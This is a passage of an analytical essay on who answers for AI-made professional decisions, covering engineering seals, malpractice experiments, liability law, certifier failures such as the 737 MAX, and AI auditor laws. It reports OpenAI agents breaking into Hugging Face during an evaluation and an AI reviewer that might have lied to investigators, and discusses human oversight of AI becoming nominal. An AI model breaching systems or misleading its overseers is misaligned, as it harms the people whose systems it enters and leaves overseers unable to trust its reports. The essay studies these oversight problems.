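Engineering has the oldest and strictest version of this rule. In the United States, a licensed engineer stamps plans with a personal seal, and building authorities rely on it. The model law that many states follow allows her to seal only work under her "responsible charge", which it defines as "direct control and personal supervision". If she seals plans that someone else prepared outside her control, she commits an offence known as plan stamping, even if the plans are sound, because she has claimed control she did not have. A state board can fine her or take away her licence.

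In 1981 two suspended walkways fell at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. During construction the steel fabricator had proposed a change to the hanging rods that doubled the load on some connections, and the structural engineers' firm approved the drawings without calculating the effect. Missouri revoked the licences of Daniel Duncan, who ran the project, and Jack Gillum, whose seal was on the plans. Gillum had not made the error himself, but by sealing the plans he had claimed charge of the work, and he had the power to insist on a calculation. He was therefore not a crumple zone, someone blamed for a failure he had little power to prevent.

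Responsible charge has never required engineers to do every calculation themselves. They routinely seal structures analysed by software that solves more equations than a person could in a lifetime. They choose the model and the loads, and check the result with rougher methods, for example by confirming that the supports carry the building's total weight. This works because the physics provides a check that does not depend on the program. In 2025 the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers considered a hypothetical engineer who had sealed AI-generated designs after only a cursory review, and found that he had not maintained responsible charge.

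If medicine adopted the engineers' rule, a doctor could not put her name on a prescription that software had issued and she had never seen. Utah, by contrast, promised not to discipline doctors for doing so. The rule would not necessarily ban such software, but the company would have to put its own name on the prescription, so patients would at least know that no doctor had been involved.

### What jurors blame doctors for

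American malpractice cases depend on whether the doctor met the standard of care, which jurors decide if the case reaches trial. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* points out that once accurate tools become normal, a doctor could be negligent for ignoring one. She might then follow the tool against her own judgement to protect herself from liability.

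Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which a patient came to harm. An AI recommended either the standard drug dose or an unusual one, and the doctor either followed or rejected the advice. Participants judged doctors who followed advice to give standard care more reasonable than those who rejected it. Rejecting unusual advice and giving standard care did not protect doctors in the same way.

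In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), over 1,300 people judged a radiologist who missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 73% when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. The corresponding lung cancer figures were 65%, 64% and 79%. Agreeing with the AI therefore gave the radiologist little protection, and disagreeing with it led more participants to side with the patient. In the brain bleed case, telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms lowered the 73% to about 49%.

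Some of this is reasonable, since a radiologist who ignores a correct warning had a better chance to avoid the error. But jurors see only the overrides that went wrong. If a radiologist correctly rejects 50 false alarms and wrongly rejects one real bleed, only the missed bleed will bring her to court. In a later experiment by some of the same researchers, about three-quarters of participants blamed a radiologist who looked at the scan once, with the AI's result already available, compared with about half when she read it both before and after seeing the result. Reading the scan first therefore seems to protect the radiologist from blame, as well as keeping her disagreement with the AI informative.

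All these participants read short written cases, without the expert witnesses, judge's instructions and long deliberation of a real trial. Most real claims also end before a jury hears them. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what doctors have reason to fear than of what courts will do.

### A law firm made of software

The alternative is to let AI do the work and hold someone other than a reviewing professional accountable for it. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates law firms in England and Wales, announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm there to provide its services through AI. The firm helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000.

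The regulator requires the system to get the client's approval before each step and bars it from proposing case law, which language models are prone to invent. Named solicitors remain accountable for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry professional insurance of at least £3 million per claim, the minimum for firms of its type. Philip Young, the solicitor who co-founded the firm, planned to check every output at first and move to samples later.

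Garfield brings all four jobs together. Its insurer can pay, the people who built the system can explain an error, and the regulator can withdraw the firm's authorisation. Its solicitors can be disciplined for the software, but unlike the hospital radiologist, they had the power to change it. The arrangement protects clients better than the people they pursue, because a debtor who gets a mistaken demand is not the firm's client and would normally have to contest it in court.

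### Makers who carry malpractice cover

The maker of the retinal program similarly accepted liability for results that no clinician reviews. The American Medical Association's policy is that developers of autonomous clinical AI are best placed to manage liability for misdiagnosis and must accept it, for example by carrying medical liability insurance. The doctor is still responsible for choosing suitable patients for the test and for acting on the result.

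European law will push makers the same way. The Product Liability Directive, which covers products that come on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims must prove a defect, damage and the link between them, but not carelessness, and a court can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. A single wrong answer is not necessarily a defect if the program errs no more often than people are entitled to expect. The Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have eased the burden of proof on victims.

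Countries can also make the hospital pay. *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* (Zhang, 2026) explains that when Chinese medical staff fail to tell a patient about a risk and harm follows, the institution must compensate the patient. In one case, a court held a hospital liable for a patient's drooping eyelid because it had not disclosed the risk, even though it had performed the operation properly. Zhang wants duties and liability to shift in steps as AI takes over more of the decision, but would never treat the AI as a legal person. Some scholars have proposed doing so, with an insurance policy in the AI's own name. No country has adopted this idea, which would let a hospital shift blame to the AI as it could to an employee hired to take the blame, but without paying a salary.

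Liability insurance pays only what the insured party owes. Politico reported in January 2026 that Doctronic had obtained a malpractice policy covering its AI, but the company denied any liability for malpractice in its terms at the time. If a court had upheld that clause, the policy might have paid patients nothing.

Insurers also need to know how often a tool fails before they can price the cover. If each error costs €200,000, then by the 3/n rule, after 3,000 cases without an error, the expected loss could still be as high as €200 per case, which could exceed the price of the test. A low premium based on good data would give outsiders useful evidence about the tool, because the insurer would lose money if it had underestimated the risk. But a low premium could also mean that the insurer expects few victims to find out about the errors.

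Faulty updates are harder to insure than ordinary medical errors because one update can cause the same mistake in a thousand clinics in the same week, which rarely happens with a thousand doctors. Insurers usually cap what they pay for that kind of risk. The United States faced a related problem with vaccines in the 1980s, when lawsuits drove manufacturers out of the market. Congress set up a fund, financed by a small tax on each dose, that pays people for recognised injuries without requiring proof of fault. A similar fund for medical AI could compensate patients for errors that nobody could have prevented. It would not give developers a reason to be careful, so a regulator would have to enforce care.

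## When the certifying role becomes nominal

A regulator can enforce care only if it can refuse approval and knows when it should. Several writers argue that regulators, professional bodies and individual reviewers will lose both abilities as AI improves, and will be left with nominal roles, which exist on paper but cannot or do not change any outcome.

### The argument that the role empties

The argument is scattered across several works, but its parts fit together as follows:

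1. A check is real only if it can change the result.
2. Changing results for the better takes competence that does not come from the AI or its maker.
3. AI that outperforms people erodes this competence, because people stop doing the work that maintains it.
4. Checks cost money and refusals cause delay, so even competent checkers gradually lose the will to refuse.
5. Approval therefore becomes a formality.

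Certification would become nominal if human certifiers lost either the competence or the will to judge the AI's work, so anyone who thinks it can stay real has to address both possibilities.

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government and found two flaws. Research on the use of algorithms suggests that people cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, partly because judging an output can be harder than producing one. The policies also reassure the public about faulty tools, which helps vendors and agencies avoid accountability for harm. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports that human review is nonetheless becoming the default safeguard in American rules for AI in government.

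The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* in the 1990s that political demands for accountability had led Britain and North America to audit almost everything, including hospitals, teaching and the environment. He also argued that the public expected more assurance than auditors could supply. Auditors often examined an organisation's control systems instead of its work, so a hospital with tidy procedures could pass an audit while treating patients badly. Josephine Maltby disputes Power's diagnosis in *There Is No Such Thing as Audit Society*, and the spread of audits does not by itself show that they are empty.

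*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and take part. If AI systems do these things instead, institutions could drift away from human interests even if each AI does what its owner wants. The paper is about whole societies, but the reasoning also applies to certifiers. An approval process that needs human experts includes people who might refuse to sign or might talk to a journalist. If the process stops needing them, it loses that protection without anyone deciding to remove it.

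The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes human oversight as weakening "task by task" as AI takes over the work that kept overseers skilled. In *HAIF*, a proposed system for managing teams of people and AI, Bara (2026) argues that managers find the cost of checking harder to justify as AI becomes more capable, even though the consequences of not checking grow. Bara has not yet tested the system in the field.

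### An agency that never refuses

A real check can change the result, but it may rarely do so. Suppose a maker gains €1 million if it gets a bad batch past an agency and loses €5 million if the agency catches it. The maker will do better by fixing the batch whenever its chance of being caught is above one in six. An agency with a good test might therefore never see or refuse a bad batch, even though its test is the reason the batches are good.

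An agency that approves everything without review could claim the same deterrent effect. Makers would soon learn that it tests nothing, but the public might not.

### Measuring a record and producing an answer

The second premise is true, but the competence it requires is narrower than it sounds. The FDA's reviewers had to recognise a weak trial of IDx-DR, not read retinas better than it did. A statistician who cannot read a mammogram can still count the cancers in a registry. Green's point that judging an output can be harder than producing it applies to sign-off, where a person judges a single answer. His own remedy depends on judging a record. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and support any planned human oversight with evidence, and the public would then review and approve the case.

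Power's objection applies to this remedy too. An agency that writes its own justification can learn to write a convincing one for a bad algorithm, so the public reviewers would need someone who can test its claims.

Working with AI may erode the skills that certifiers need. Some of the best evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced polyp-detection software, and looked only at examinations done without it. Endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The study was observational, so different patients or heavier workloads may explain part of the drop. If the software did reduce endoscopists' skill, the skill they lost was finding polyps, which people running trials of the software do not use.

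Certifiers rely on people who can do the work without AI when they decide what to measure. Clinical experts told NICE why the extra polyps found by software might prevent less cancer than expected, and a statistician who had never worked with endoscopists would probably have missed that. If nobody had examined a bowel without software for 20 years, fewer people could give such a warning. The World Economic Forum's article proposes that organisations require regular work without AI, as airlines require pilots to fly without the autopilot. A certifier needs only a few dozen such practitioners, which is much cheaper than keeping a whole profession in practice.

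Some answers are also easy to check without the skill needed to produce them, as the Lean proofs showed. The premise about competence is strongest for answers that are hard to check and have no clear outcome to judge them by, such as a policy report or a legal strategy. Bara points out that an AI can write a 20-page report in seconds, while validating it takes hours of work by the same skilled people whose time the organisation wanted to save. A body that certifies such reports has little to rely on besides its own experts' opinion.

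Certifiers also need expertise that is independent of the AI's maker. According to the World Economic Forum's article, the European Union's AI Office has to draw much of its expertise from the organisations it regulates, because few people elsewhere have it.

### Checking one AI with another

Certifiers short of experts could have a second AI answer the same questions and investigate every disagreement. This works to the extent that the two systems make different mistakes. Let each be wrong with probability p on yes-or-no questions, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The chance that both are wrong about the same case is

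p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

If p is 2% and the errors are independent, both AIs are wrong in 4 of 10,000 cases, so the second AI exposes 196 of the first one's 200 errors. If ρ is instead 0.44, the average that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found among leading models, both are wrong in about 90 cases and the second AI exposes only about 110 errors. The table adds a specialist who is wrong five times as often as either system but whose errors are independent of theirs.

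| Second reader | Own error rate | Correlation with the tool's errors | Disagreements to investigate, per 10,000 | Tool's errors exposed, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another AI | 2% | 0 | 392 | 196 |
| Another AI | 2% | 0.44 | 220 | 110 |
| Specialist | 10% | 0 | 1,160 | 180 |

The specialist exposes far more errors than the related AI, despite being much less accurate. She also makes more work for the certifier, which has to settle 1,160 disagreements to find those errors. The correlation of 0.44 comes from models that judged answers to general questions, so the correlation between two medical tools could be higher or lower. A certifier can measure that correlation only on cases where it knows the truth from another source.

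An AI checker might also have reasons to mislead, which a correlation does not measure. In August 2026 the research organisation METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, which would have taken one reader about 29 working weeks at one minute per message. The investigators had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read them, and the work took six days, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it "lied or deliberately presented a misleading picture". Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report, called it a "slop-vestigation" because it relied heavily on AI. He had little choice, since the alternative was to read a small sample.

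### Losing the will to refuse

It is sensible to check somewhat less as a tool improves, because each hour of review finds fewer errors. A fairly small check can still catch a serious failure, though it will miss small declines. Suppose a tool errs in 0.5% of cases until a faulty update raises that to 5%. A certifier re-examines 100 random cases a month by a reliable method, and suspends approval if it finds three or more errors. It has an 88% chance of catching the faulty update in the first month. While the tool works properly, the rule will cause a false alarm about once every six years.

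Suspending approval when the third error turns up is harder. Patients face delays at once, the maker complains, and a minister may ask why a tool that is better than any doctor has been switched off. The officials who approve a bad update, by contrast, may have changed jobs before anyone notices the harm. Setting the consequence in advance, like the automatic return to full review in Nolla Health's pilot, helps because nobody then has to make an unpopular decision.

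There is little direct evidence yet on how certifiers of AI that outperforms experts behave under this pressure. But in the past, certifiers have depended on the firms they certified, and two well-documented failures give some idea of which premise matters most.

### The 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers. Engineers employed by Boeing checked Boeing's designs on the agency's behalf. The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had new software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

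A 2020 report by the House transportation committee described how the Boeing 737 MAX was certified. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result catastrophic. Some of the engineers delegated to work on the FAA's behalf knew this but did not tell the agency. Boeing later allowed MCAS to move the tail about four times as far as in the original design, and key FAA officials did not know. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegated engineers who responded reported possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

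The FAA did not need to be better than Boeing at designing aircraft to catch the flaw in MCAS, the flight-control software on the 737 MAX. A competent engineer could have asked what MCAS would do if its one sensor failed. But the agency had to know how far the software could move the tail, and the people who knew worked for Boeing.

In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve individually each engineer to whom it delegates certification work, banned interference with that work and obliged manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. It also stopped the agency from rewarding its managers for keeping to manufacturers' schedules. The engineers still work for Boeing, however, and in January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX because workers had not refitted four bolts. The FAA had taken over issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX in 2019.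 Since September 2025 it has let Boeing issue some of them again, with Boeing's inspectors and its own alternating weeks. The FAA can learn whether Boeing's inspectors are as strict as its own by comparing the defects that airlines later find in each week's aircraft.

### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system since 1997. Its auditors announced their visits in advance and examined documents, not implants. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted that his staff hid the evidence before the auditors came. In March 2010, French government inspectors following up reports of ruptured implants found the industrial silicone. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world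 had PIP implants.

This was easy to check, because a laboratory could have identified the gel in a single implant and the company's purchase records would have shown that it was buying too little medical gel. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that the rules of the time had not given notified bodies a general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to do so only if they had evidence that something might be wrong, and auditors who looked only at prepared documents were unlikely to find any. A French appeal court nevertheless found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

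European rules now require notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples, and a lead auditor may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. National authorities also examine the notified bodies more closely. Manufacturers still choose and pay their notified body, so a strict one can lose business to a lenient one. The FDA also charges device makers fees, but the fees are due whatever it decides, and makers cannot take their applications to another US regulator instead.

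Both certifiers lacked access to facts that the company's employees already knew, and both had made it easy for the company to control what they saw. Neither failed because the product was too advanced for it to judge. This suggests that independence and access deserve at least as much attention as competence. But we know about these failures because the fault was obvious once somebody looked. If a certifier approved an AI with a flaw that nobody could recognise, we might never learn of the failure.

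### Private verifiers of AI developers

In 2026 Illinois and California passed laws on outside auditors for AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The rule covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

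California's governor signed SB 813 in September. The enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) directs the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a system by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to hire one, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

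| | Illinois | California (SB 813) |
|---|---|---|
| Must a developer hire a verifier? | Yes, every year | No |
| Who pays? | The developer | The developer may, at "reasonable market rates" |
| May pay depend on the result? | No | No |
| What happens after a bad report? | The developer publishes it, with redactions | A court may consider the audit in a later lawsuit |
| Who oversees the verifier? | No agency has this task | An agency that can suspend or end its designation |

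Neither law lets a verifier stop a release. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, an Illinois auditor can report that a developer departed from the rules, but only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the audit rule covers, $3 million is about 0.6% of annual revenue. An adverse report would probably hurt a developer more through its effect on customers and investors than through fines.

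The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act, which mainly requires the developer to write a safety framework and follow it. Because the developer defines the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, a developer that set lax thresholds and respected them could get a clean report. This is close to what Power described, since the auditor examines the company's controls and not the safety of its models. The audit still has some value, because a company that quietly dropped a published promise would risk exposure. The act also requires large developers to run an anonymous channel for employees to report concerns. A channel like this could have helped the Boeing engineers who feared the consequences of speaking up.

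Under both laws, a verifier's pay cannot depend on its findings, but a developer can hire someone else next year. Very few companies are large enough for the Illinois rule to cover, so an auditor with five of them as clients might lose a fifth of its income by offending one. To address a similar weakness in financial auditing after the Enron scandal, Congress created a board in 2002 that inspects the firms that audit public companies, every year for the largest ones, and limited how long the same partner may lead an audit. Illinois has no such inspectors. California's agency could take on that role, and a developer could choose a verifier designated in California for its Illinois audit. An earlier version of SB 813, analysed by a California State Assembly committee in July, would have given the work to a new commission on AI standards and safety instead of an existing agency.

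An inspector would also need to see the evidence. The Illinois auditor can see unredacted material, although the developer can restrict copying and note-taking and require the auditor to read it on the premises. The state receives a redacted report. The developer keeps the full version, and DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to it. So officials who suspected that an auditor had been too lenient might not be able to check.

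The METR investigation also raises a problem about money. It used about $400,000 worth of computing credits that OpenAI supplied free, so the company under investigation provided both the budget and the model that read the evidence. That does not show that the findings were wrong, and they were unflattering to OpenAI, but another company could refuse to help an investigator it disliked. Europe has a public body better placed to ask awkward questions, a panel of 60 independent experts established in June 2026. The panel can alert the European Commission to a dangerous model, which activates the Commission's powers to investigate. The Next Web notes that creating the panel does not settle who would pay for the computing.

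### What an outsider can observe

An outsider cannot see whether a certifier still has the competence and will to refuse, but can observe many of the effects of both. The two agencies from the opening thought experiment show how much an outsider can learn this way. The Inspectorate re-examines a sample of patients from each monthly batch, while the Stamp Office approves everything.

Refusals and withdrawals are the easiest evidence to collect, although their absence reveals little when the AI is good. Officials should also be free to act on a refusal. A body like Utah's medical board, which could only advise, would not meet this condition however often it objected.

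Planted errors reveal more. Suppose somebody secretly reverses one answer in ten in a batch, and the Inspectorate re-examines 100 patients and refuses the batch if it finds more than five errors. It will refuse about 94% of such batches, and the Stamp Office will refuse none. Governments already run such tests. In 2014 the US Government Accountability Office made 12 fictitious applications for subsidised health insurance by telephone and online, and 11 were approved. The agency must not know when the test is coming, since PIP's inspections were useless because they were announced.

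It also matters whether the certifier has test data that the maker has never seen, because a maker can tune its AI to a known test. The Inspectorate has such data, which come from new examinations of this month's patients, while the Stamp Office has no test data. If an agency relies on a stored set of images, an outsider could ask how it keeps them private and whether the AI does noticeably worse on new ones.

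Time is even simpler to measure. If each re-examination takes half an hour, the Inspectorate needs about 50 staff hours per batch, and its payroll should show them. Cigna's doctors, who spent 1.2 seconds per claim, would have failed this test. Working enough hours does not prove that anyone paid attention, so time is useful mainly for identifying the worst cases.

An outsider cannot tell the agencies apart today by who funds them, because a maker may fund an honest inspector and taxpayers may fund a lazy one. But funding helps predict how the agencies will change. If the maker could cut the Inspectorate's funding after a refusal, an outsider should expect fewer refusals in later years and should keep planting errors. Penalties also help predict change, provided the certifier bears them itself and cannot pass them to an insurer. If officials at the Stamp Office lost their jobs for approving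 a planted batch, their successors would probably start checking.

A third agency would be harder to catch. The Echo Office gives every case to a second AI from the same family as the first, and investigates whenever they disagree. It refuses bad batches, spends money and keeps careful records. With the figures used earlier, an error rate of 2% and a correlation of 0.44, it would notice about 99% of reversed answers, because both AIs nearly always get the original case right. But it would notice only 55% of the first AI's real mistakes.

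An outsider who tested the Echo Office only with reversed answers would therefore think it excellent. To find its weakness, the outsider would have to plant real mistakes by the AI, such as cases where it cleared a patient and an eye specialist later found the disease. Collecting enough of these cases might take years, and somebody has to keep sending a few cleared patients to specialists.
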